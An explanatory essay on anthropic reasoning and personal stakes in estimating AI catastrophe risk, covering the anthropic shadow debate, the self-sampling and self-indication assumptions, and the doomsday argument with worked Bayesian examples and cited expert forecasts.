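# Self-locating reasoning and personal stakes in judgements of AI catastrophe risk

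## What does it mean to judge AI catastrophe by its bearing on oneself?

Researchers, professional forecasters and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now argue in public about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People who follow the argument often refer to their own situation. One person says, "We have always survived, so we probably will." Another says, "I could die of this." A third says, "I want to live to see it," meaning the cures and discoveries that a very capable AI might bring.

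The speaker who remarks on survival is inferring how dangerous the world is from the fact that people like her are still here. Someone who says "I could die of this" is only saying what she would lose in a catastrophe, just as the person who wants to live to see it is only saying what he would gain if things went well. So a person can treat facts about herself as evidence of the risk, or she can consider her stake in the outcome, which is whatever she stands to gain or lose in life, money, status or meaning. Fear of dying is a reason for caution and hope of a cure is a reason to accept some risk, but neither changes how likely a catastrophe is.

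### Credence, value and decision

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, such as the claim that a catastrophe will happen. How bad the catastrophe would be, and for whom, is a matter of value. Deciding what risk is worth taking requires some answer to both how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

A small example shows how a stake can properly change a decision and leave the credence alone. Ana and Ben live beside the same river and have read the same flood records. Each has a credence of 10% that it will flood this year, and an insurer offers each of them a policy for $500. Ana keeps $3,000 worth of old furniture on her ground floor, and Ben keeps $20,000 worth of equipment on his. Ana's expected loss is 0.10 × $3,000, or $300, which is less than the policy costs, so on money alone she should do without it. Ben's is 0.10 × $20,000, or $2,000, and he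 should buy. In general the policy is worth its price when

p × L > c

where p is the credence in a flood, L the loss and c the cost of the policy. With these figures the line falls at a loss of $5,000. Ana and Ben differ only in L.

Ben would be wrong to conclude that the river is more dangerous than Ana thinks just because he has much more to lose. He would also be wrong to talk himself into believing that the river was safe because he could not afford the policy. This second error is motivated reasoning, which means forming or keeping a belief partly because one wants it to be true or gains from holding it. The gain need not be financial, since a belief can also be comforting, flattering or what one's colleagues expect. Ben's stake can legitimately affect his estimate by giving him more reason than Ana to pay a surveyor for a better one. He should then change it because of the surveyor's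 findings, which should change Ana's estimate just as much.

For people who advise on AI policy, too, estimating a risk is separate from deciding whether to accept it. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reported on its survey of national security professionals, which was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Two respondents with the same estimate could disagree about whether the risk was tolerable if one cared more about leadership.

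### When the self is evidence

Whether a fact about oneself is evidence depends on how evidence changes a credence in the first place. The standard account is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, this becomes

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable E would be if A were true with how probable it would be if B were true. If E is equally probable on both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The formula has no term for what anyone stands to lose.

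In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) uses Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net to show how easily people misjudge the likelihood ratio. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond has any small fish. Hypothesis A is that it has none, and hypothesis B is that half its fish are small. If the net takes fish at random, the first ten fish are certain to be large under A but have only a 1-in-1,024 chance of all being large under B, so those ten alone multiply the odds of A against B by 1,024. But if small fish slip through the holes in the net, the catch would consist of large fish under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay the same however many fish are caught.

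A better net would fix the first problem, but no instrument can help when the filter is the observer's own existence. An observation selection effect is a limit on what evidence can be seen, set by the conditions an observer needs in order to exist. Bostrom's example is the evolution of intelligent life on Earth, which isn't evidence that such life evolves easily on similar planets. Anyone who considers the question must come from a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are, so the observation is equally probable whether intelligent life arises easily or hardly ever. Even polling every intelligent species in the cosmos would not help, because all of them would report that intelligent life had arisen on their planet.

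Bostrom adds, however, that the existence of observers does count against a hypothesis that makes life so improbable that it would have arisen nowhere. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White dispute the basic reasoning. They take the evidence to be that life arose on *this* planet, which is more probable if life arises easily. Bostrom rejects their reading, but the disagreement shows that even the simplest case depends on how one describes the evidence.

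This trap differs from the more familiar one of relying on survivors' tales. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 of a man whose hosts showed him a temple picture of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. He asked where he could see the ones who had drowned after their vows. Anyone on shore could have noticed that those sailors were missing, so Bostrom does not count the case as an observation selection effect. An extinction would leave nobody to notice, which is the difficulty with "we have always survived". This difficulty gives rise to the debate over the anthropic shadow, the past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers.

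Anthropic reasoning is the general name for drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 and, by Bostrom's account, regrets it, because the reasoning concerns observers of any kind, not just humans. The term is unrelated to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, whose employees also take part in the debate about AI risk.

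### Two rules for self-locating evidence

Much of the evidence in anthropic reasoning is self-locating, meaning that it is about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. A traveller with a perfect map of a city may still not know that she is standing at its north gate. To use such a fact in Bayes' rule, one needs a prior probability of being this observer rather than another. Philosophers have two main rules for assigning this probability.

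Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom defends, one should reason as if one were a random draw from all actual observers in one's reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom rejects SIA, but some of his critics accept it alongside SSA.

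Suppose a fair coin toss decided how many people would ever exist, ten on heads and a hundred on tails. Each person lives alone in a room and knows the set-up. A woman in one of the rooms who follows SSA alone gives heads and tails even odds before she looks at anything else, because people would exist either way. If she also accepts SIA, she gives tails odds of 10 to 1, because ten times as many people exist on tails.

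In a variant of this case, ten of the doors are red however the coin fell, and any others are blue. She sees that her door is red. If her reference class is everybody, a red door was certain on heads and had a one-in-ten chance on tails, so SSA alone gives her odds of 10 to 1 on heads. If her reference class contains only people behind red doors, a red door was certain either way, so SSA alone gives her even odds. Her choice of reference class therefore changes her credence in heads from 91% to 50%. If she also accepts SIA, her odds are even with either reference class.

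Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, showed that this cancellation holds in general, provided that the reference class includes everyone who could have observed what one has observed. He considers SSA's dependence on a reference class a serious fault. Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing prior odds, on which people also differ. Neal answers that prior odds express a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class expresses no factual belief and so should not alter one. He would drop both SSA and SIA and condition on the fact that someone with all of one's memories exists. This usually gives the same answers as using SSA and SIA together.

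His objection seems right, though it does not by itself show which rule to use instead. The choice matters in practice for AI risk because SSA without SIA supports the doomsday argument, which takes a person's place in the order of human births as a sign that extinction is near. Adding SIA cancels that argument.

### Why AI catastrophe invites both habits

Someone forecasting AI catastrophe has no earlier cases to count and would be affected by the outcome. An insurer estimating the risk of car crashes, by contrast, can count many earlier crashes, hardly any of which involved the insurer.

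Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work behind modern AI, called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade not unreasonable. In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, it is tempting to rely instead on humanity's long record of survival or on the feeling of living at an unusual moment.

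Published estimates vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years: 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2.1%, while AI experts gave 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Some called the risk low, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, and others said that too little is known to give a figure.

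Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, and people define it differently. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest round, from December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superhuman AI, gave that median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". His description leaves out the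 possibility that humans survive but are permanently disempowered, and it adds the condition that we keep building AI.

Personal estimates vary even more in their time spans and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50%, with no time span, and the 70% within three years that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These two figures cannot be ranked against each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a probability of extinction is uninformative without its time span and assumptions, and that the collapse of civilisation is a different event from extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and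 "existential" interchangeably. They would reserve "existential risk" for extinction. The wider usage, common among philosophers, also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which people could live through.

A person who forecasts human extinction also has their own life at stake. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). "Us" includes both men and everyone who read their words. A car insurer can stand outside the accidents it forecasts, but someone who forecasts extinction would not be alive to see the forecast come true.

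Such a number may differ from a reader's own chance of dying, though she is likely to take it that way. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance, assuming rapid AI progress, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If it killed barely more than a tenth, someone at average risk who lived through the whole period would have about a 1% chance of dying in it. If it killed everyone, the chance would be 10%. Her risk also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. The same experts gave 5% by 2050, so about half of the risk falls after that, when a woman who is sixty today would be in her mid-eighties or older.

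## Does our survival so far hide how dangerous the world is?

People who call forecasts of extinction far-fetched point out that humanity has survived every eruption, asteroid strike and plague in its past. The usual objection, that this record is weak evidence because a species can only look back on catastrophes it survived, is mostly wrong for natural hazards. The record is weak evidence about AI, but mainly because it is short and concerns other dangers.

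### The case for a shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that risk analysts systematically underestimate the kinds of catastrophe that could have wiped out all observers. Their simplest model has one stretch of history, say a million years, and one kind of disaster, a supervolcanic eruption. The eruption happens with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q, and if it doesn't, humanity survives for certain. By Bayes' rule, someone alive at the end of the period should put the probability that there was an eruption at

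PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In one example, the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive it (Q) is 0.1. Out of 2,000 planets like Earth, an eruption would strike 1,000, and people would survive on 100 of those. People would also survive on all 1,000 planets without an eruption. Only 100 of the 1,100 planets that still have people, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, so the survivors' history understates the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

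The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For very rare eruptions it approaches 1/Q, which is 10 here, and it has no upper limit as Q falls towards zero. If nobody could survive an eruption, anyone alive to check the record would find no eruptions in it, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for such events we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

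They expected the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and that scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Their examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. When they plotted the Earth's known impact craters by size and age, they found almost no large, recent ones. An object 100 km across that struck in the last million years would have left nobody to find its crater, so they did not treat this gap as a sign that giant impactors are rare. They listed AI among human-made dangers, but they mainly analysed natural ones.

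### Why the two effects cancel

The calculation above derives what survivors will see from a known eruption rate. A geologist has the opposite problem of estimating the rate from the eruptions she has counted. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the case for the shadow confuses these two problems.

Suppose her record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which people survived, and she knows that Q is 0.1. She compares two hypotheses. The first is that P is 1/11, the frequency of eruptions in her record. The second is that P is 1/2, which is that frequency multiplied by the correction of 5.5.

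| Observation | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Odds for 1/11 against 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 39.1% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that people survive | 9.9% | 38.6% | 1 to 3.9 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 |
| For comparison: one head in eleven flips of a coin | 38.6% | 0.54% | 72 to 1 |

If she takes survival as given, a single eruption favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But surviving eleven periods is 281 times more probable at the lower rate. Combining the two ratios gives odds of 72 to 1 for the lower rate, the same odds she would get by treating eruptions as heads in a series of coin tosses and ignoring extinction.

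Thomas attributes the error to base-rate neglect, which means focusing on new evidence and ignoring how probable the hypothesis already was. A negative test makes it less likely that a patient has a disease, but if her doctors were already almost certain she had it, she probably still does. Similarly, an eruption in the record makes a high rate more likely, but long survival had already made a high rate very unlikely.

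The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same place. It has N occasions on which a disaster could happen, a chance α of disaster on each, and a chance β that a disaster kills everyone. The probability that observers survive and find k disasters in their past is proportional to

α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

The part of the formula that contains α is the same as the formula for k heads in N coin flips, and deadliness enters only through a separate factor. For any β below 1, the formula is therefore highest when α equals k/N, the observed frequency. In one of the paper's examples, there are two disasters on four occasions, so the best estimate of α is one half and needs no correction.

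Thomas compares the survivor in the case where every eruption is fatal to someone who has watched a coin land tails 1,000 times. That person should be confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The chance is probably a little above zero, since it can't be below, but that is true of any coin and doesn't depend on anyone's death.

### Jack, Jill and a barking dog

Many people accept this arithmetic for coins but still feel that survival is different, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas tries to dispel this feeling by changing an ordinary case one step at a time.

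To estimate a coin's chance of landing heads, Jacob flips it many times and counts the heads. His dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she never barks. Given the number of heads, the probability of her silence is the same whatever the coin's bias, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. If he had lost count, her silence would be useful because it would suggest that there were few heads.

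In the Earth version of the case, an eruption takes the place of heads, and a fatal eruption takes the place of a bark. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth's history. She finds a certain frequency of eruptions, none of them fatal. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so the shadow does not affect her evidence, and she can reason just as Jacob does.

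Jack lives on Earth and has read the same records. He and Jill know of each other's existence and agree about the history of both planets. The only relevant difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". For this to justify different estimates, "I am Jack" would have to be more probable at some eruption rates than at others, even after Jack has taken into account all the evidence he shares with Jill. Thomas sees no reason to think it is. Both people exist at every rate their evidence leaves open, and the natural view is that Jack was equally likely to be either of them.

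Bostrom's fishing net example, borrowed from Eddington, seems to point the other way, since an angler whose net has large holes learns nothing about small fish. Thomas answers that this depends on why the holes are large. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, large holes would be strong evidence that the pond had no small ones. Similarly, he says, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal. Neither version matches Jack's position exactly, but they show that a filter on what we can see doesn't by itself make the result uninformative, because it also matters how likely anyone was to get through the filter.

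### The premise about chance

The argument relies on a rule that connects credence with chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a chance p of landing heads, and has no special information about the flip, should have a credence of p that it will. Thomas applies the rule to people who know who they are, as people normally do.

One could instead apply it to a person who has forgotten who he is. Suppose Jacob knows only that he exists and is a person. Learning his name should then make him favour worlds with fewer people, just as, under SSA, the woman behind the red door favoured the toss that created fewer. If a coin toss affects how many people will ever live, he can match his credence to the known chance either before or after he learns his name, but not both. Thomas prefers to match it after, because he finds it unreasonable for everyday estimates of chance to depend on how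 many people a coin toss might create. He expects other philosophers to dispute this.

Rejecting his choice does not restore the anthropic shadow. Someone who rejects it would change her estimate because different eruption rates go with different numbers of people. Jill's estimate would change for the same reason, although her existence never depended on luck on Earth. This is the effect of birth order on credence that drives the doomsday argument.

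Neither SSA nor SIA restores the anthropic shadow in a simple case. Suppose a billion people live before some danger, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives it. The danger had either a 90% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the two were equally likely at the outset. A woman who finds herself living afterwards should favour the 10% chance by 9 to 1 under both SIA and SSA with all humans as her reference class. The rules agree because every history in which she could be living afterwards contains two billion people.

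### Blue skies and loaded guns

Toby Crisford's essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* reached much the same conclusion by taking death out of the example. On an imaginary planet, catastrophes never harm anyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People whose sky is still blue after a million years will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than expected from the true rate. That doesn't mean they should raise their estimate of the rate, because a blue sky is more probable when catastrophes are rare. Anyone who defends the anthropic shadow has to explain why being alive should count differently as evidence from seeing a blue sky.

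One reader imagined creatures that could not live under a green sky, and argued that they should take the blue sky as given and ask only how many catastrophes a surviving world would have had. He has since disowned the argument. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) makes the broader criticism that the reasoning Bostrom popularised applies to any group of things that have passed through a selection, and has no special connection with observers.

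Crisford found one case in which the anthropic shadow would hold. It requires a great many inhabited planets and a reference class containing only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. Some such observers would then exist whether catastrophes were common or rare, so being one of them would be no evidence either way. But "the same point" is hard to define for aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. A wider class that includes earlier observers brings back the cancellation and introduces some of the doomsday argument. Bostrom himself rejects the doomsday argument because its conclusion changes so much with the choice of class, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow should be rejected for the same reason.

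In Crisford's most persuasive example, a player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger, survives, and must play another round with either gun. If he had learned nothing from surviving, he would have no reason to prefer the gun in his hand. Yet people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch do so about once in 1,000 games. Jonas Moss, whose comments led Crisford to add this version, had at first defended the view that a survivor learns nothing.

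A similar test is to consider what a person would plan before the danger begins. Suppose that 64 people each receive a machine. Half of the machines are harmless, and the rest have a 50% chance of killing the user each time. Everyone must write down in advance what risk they will assign to a sixth use if they survive the first five, and an accurate forecast earns money for their children whether they live or die. After five uses, all 32 people with harmless machines are alive, and so, on average, is one of the other 32. A survivor's risk on the sixth use is therefore half of 1 in 33, or about 1.5%. Someone who refused to learn from survival would still put it at 25%, as it was on the first use. Nobody would choose that policy in advance, so a person who intends to reason by the anthropic shadow has grounds to change her mind before she starts.

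This test can't be applied to the eruptions and impacts that preceded our species, because no human was around to make plans before them. For those, one has to fall back on Thomas's argument. But the test applies directly to the adults who now worry about AI, because they were alive before today's systems existed.

### Two attempts to correct the record

Before Thomas, several researchers had accepted that survival was suspect evidence and looked for estimates that did not depend on it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy a planet or permanently sterilise it. They thought that the Earth's long survival could not even rule out such an event every 10,000 years in a typical region of space, because however frequent these events were, we would find ourselves in a region that had escaped them.

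For some dangers, they could check other planets. A planet that had collapsed into a black hole would keep its mass and still pull on the orbits of the others, so they could tell that no planet from Mercury to Neptune had collapsed. Vacuum decay was harder to assess. This hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state would spread at the speed of light and arrive without warning. To limit how often it could happen, they used the fact that the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If space were often sterilised, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. Because the Earth formed late, they concluded with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average, or less than once every 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

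Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the method fails for most of the dangers on their list. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If the danger to each planet begins only when the planet forms, and runs at a constant rate, then early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, and we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The method works only for a danger that existed before the planet did. Vacuum decay is such a danger, and it is the one for which the longer version of the paper relies on formation dates.

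Thomas instead objects that Tegmark and Bostrom left out the evidence that this region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, an objection that also applies to vacuum decay. They took the existence of observers as given and asked only what the Earth's late formation added. When Thomas includes the missing evidence and applies the same 5% threshold, he gets a typical interval of at least 4.5 billion years. By trying to avoid a bias, Tegmark and Bostrom made their estimate less reassuring than the full evidence allows.

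Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked from the age of our species. If natural causes give extinction a constant rate of μ per year, the probability of lasting t years is

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less probable with an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 than with a negligible risk, and about ten times less probable with an annual risk of 1 in 87,000. "An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" therefore concludes that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

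They then tested whether a selection effect could have biased the result. Early humans couldn't date fossils to work out how long they had existed, so the model adds a delay before a species can observe its own past. When that step happens by chance, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 by less than 2. The correction is small because if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that became observers would have done so very early, and they would be looking back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

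The correction becomes severe only if the step always takes the same amount of time. If every species needed 200,000 years to produce observers, every observer's species would be at least that old, and on this analysis the survival record would provide no information about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible, because chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change.

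Thomas thinks they did not need to argue about it. Their adjusted formula takes it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and counts only the rest of the record as evidence. But lasting that long is itself evidence that the extinction rate is low. When he includes it, every version of the model gives the original limits, even the one with a fixed delay. Both sides therefore reach nearly the same figures for natural risk, and they disagree mainly about whether those figures ever needed defending.

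### Failed prophecies

Outside academic papers, the topic entry *Anthropic shadow*, on a website for the effective altruism movement, describes the bias as an established effect. The idea also appears in arguments about AI. Ryan Briggs pointed out that people have often predicted that superhuman beings would transform or end the world, and that these predictions have always failed. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay from the blog Cold Button Issues, replies that only survivors can notice a failed doomsday prediction, so we can't judge from past failures how accurate such predictions are.

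Our survival is some evidence about how good predictions of doom are. Suppose a preacher announced ten dooms and gave each an even chance of killing everyone. If his figures were right, humanity had a 1 in 1,024 chance of living through all ten. If the dooms were imaginary, they posed no threat. Our survival therefore multiplies the odds against him by about a thousand. A reader called Toby made this objection to the essay with a coin and a painted tile. The essayist answered that a person can see a tile of either colour but can't observe being dead. Toby agreed that this was a difference but asked why it should change the answer, and he got no reason. Jill could have seen a dead Earth from Mars, and she would still count the ten failures against the preacher.

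The failed predictions count against the preacher and anyone who forecasts as he did. They also suggest that people are too ready to predict the end of the world, which is a fair reason to start out sceptical of AI warnings. But an argument about how AI systems behave under training doesn't depend on scripture and has to be judged on its merits. The essay mentions this reply but passes over it in favour of the shadow, which is the weaker of the two. Briggs said in the comments that his main point was how closely AI warnings resemble messianic prophecy. He also gave some weight to Jason Wagner's suggestion that the danger might be real and that people fall back on familiar stories because they find it hard to describe.

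In any case, many warnings about AI have not been proved wrong. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, humanity's survival to 2026 doesn't contradict her estimate. Nor would its survival to 2101, because she gave that a 90% chance.

### Expecting to survive because one always has

The opposite mistake is to treat a personal record of survival as a guarantee. The record limits how high a person's past risk could plausibly have been, but it can't show that the risk will stay the same. A woman of sixty has woken up on some 22,000 mornings. From that alone, she might conclude that her daily risk of dying was tiny and would stay so, but she also knows that the risk rises with age.

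A stranger version draws on an interpretation of quantum physics in which the universe keeps branching, so that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. Believers in "quantum immortality" add that a person will always find herself in a branch where she lives. Miller and Turchin take this idea seriously and apply it to AI in a thought experiment. If a person is bound to survive, she will do so either through extraordinary luck or because the risk was small all along. They ask whether she can therefore bet now that the risk is small. They also wonder whether a war over Taiwan that slowed AI development might be the kind of lucky escape she should expect.

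Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is harmless and that it has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If she is alive once the danger has passed, she should then put the probability that it was harmless at 91%. But she hasn't survived the danger yet, so her credence now should be 50%. A bet that she can collect only if she lives may be worth taking at other odds, but that is because of the bet's terms and gives her no evidence about AI. Even if quantum immortality were true, the people around her would still die in most of the branches where AI was dangerous, and a forecast of catastrophe is about that risk.

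### What the AI record can and cannot show

Most harm from AI so far, such as a chatbot leaking private data or an automated system giving dangerous medical advice, has left plenty of people alive to report it. In the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, the probability of surviving such an event, Q, is then 1, and PQ / (1 − P + PQ) reduces to P, the probability of the event itself. So even someone who believes in the anthropic shadow doesn't need to correct the count of these incidents for it. She still has to account for ordinary distortions, such as companies hiding their failures or incidents rising only because use has risen.

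Estimating the risk of extinction from these counts is harder, because one also needs to know how often an incident of a given kind would become a catastrophe. Our survival provides some evidence about this. If each of 100 similar incidents had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been less than 1 in 30,000. If each had carried a 1% chance, it would have been 37%. Surviving many incidents is therefore good evidence that incidents of that kind are not very deadly with the systems involved, but much weaker evidence about more capable systems.

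Our survival so far is very weak evidence about the risk, because the period is so short. Hinton called a 10% risk within a decade not unreasonable. If that risk were spread evenly over the ten years, humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving the first four, so surviving them would hardly be evidence against that figure. It would be even weaker evidence if the risk grows as AI systems become more capable.

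We can't use the much longer record of natural catastrophes to estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the last few hundred thousand years. An annual risk of natural extinction below 1 in 87,000 is compatible with almost any level of risk from AI. If anything, it suggests that someone who thinks extinction is likely this century should expect the cause to be a human invention rather than a natural hazard such as a volcano.

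Natural events can sometimes be used to put an upper limit on the danger of a new technology, as Tegmark and Bostrom did for particle accelerators. Some physicists feared that accelerators might set off vacuum decay or create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, at a rate that Tegmark and Bostrom took to be at least 1,000 times higher. They combined this with their limit of one catastrophe per billion years to put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Kent disputes the factor of 1,000, which falls to ten on more cautious assumptions. The form of the argument is still sound, because similar collisions have already happened naturally. But it can't be used to limit the risk from AI, because nothing in the geological record corresponds to training a machine that can outthink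 the people who built it.

Some people who accept the shadow also conclude that the world may be fragile. If the Earth has avoided disaster only by luck, its climate or crust might be close to breaking point, and a small human disturbance could be enough to push it over. The first step fails for the reasons Thomas gives, since long survival is evidence that it didn't depend on so much luck. But part of the worry remains even without the shadow, because surviving past stresses doesn't show that the Earth can withstand greater ones. A bridge that has carried carts for a century may not hold a loaded lorry, and we would need other evidence to know whether it could.

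## Does our place in the order of births suggest that extinction is near?

Our survival so far is mild evidence that the world is not very dangerous, but the doomsday argument draws a much gloomier conclusion from when we were born. If humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, people alive today are among the earliest humans who will ever live, which would be an odd coincidence, whereas our position is quite ordinary if humanity dies out soon. Brandon Carter devised the argument, which makes this reasoning quantitative, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA) without the self-indication assumption (SIA), and there are good reasons to reject that combination.

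### A thousand to one

Neal sets out the argument with two hypotheses. Either 100 billion humans will ever be born, because we destroy ourselves fairly soon, or 100 trillion will, because our descendants settle the galaxy. Suppose a woman thinks the two equally likely and knows that she is roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans as her reference class, she treats her birth rank r as a random draw from the N humans who will ever live. For any N of at least r,

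P(r | N) = 1/N

Her rank therefore has a probability of 1 in 100 billion if the history is short and 1 in 100 trillion if it is long. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of the short history, so her credence in the long one falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

Her odds shift only because she treats her own birth rank as a random draw. She has learned nothing about weapons, diseases or AI. If she had considered only the fact that at least 60 billion people have been born, her odds would have stayed even, because that fact is certain on both hypotheses.

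As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If she used even this low estimate as her prior for the short history, the same calculation would raise it to 98%.

But "soon" is used loosely here. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 40 billion births of the short history would take about 300 years. The argument favours a history that ends around 2100, after about 70 billion births, over one that ends after 100 billion by a factor of only 1.4. So even someone who accepts the argument gets almost no reason from it to expect extinction this century rather than in the two after it.

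One common reply is that future people don't exist yet, so nobody could have been one of them. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) quotes Leslie's answer. In his example, an experiment gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you live in. If everyone in your position bet on the earlier century, three would win and 5,000 would lose, so you should bet on the later one. Leslie is right that the order of events doesn't prevent this kind of reasoning. But in his example both groups are certain to exist, whereas the doomsday argument is about whether the later group will exist.

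### How SIA cancels the shift

Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the later 5,000 people get emeralds, and that the experiment is run 1,000 times. In about 500 runs only the first three people get emeralds, and in the other 500 the later group does too. There are therefore about 1,500 early recipients in total across each kind of run. A woman who learns that she is an early recipient should give even odds on whether there will be a later group. Using SSA alone, she would give odds of about 1,668 to 1 against a later group.

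SIA produces the even odds by adjusting her credence before she learns her place. In Neal's example, the long history has 1,000 times as many people, so her existence favours it by 1,000 to 1. Learning that she is the 60 billionth human then favours the short history by 1,000 to 1, which returns her to the 50% she started with. If she had started at 5% for the short history, she would end at 5%.

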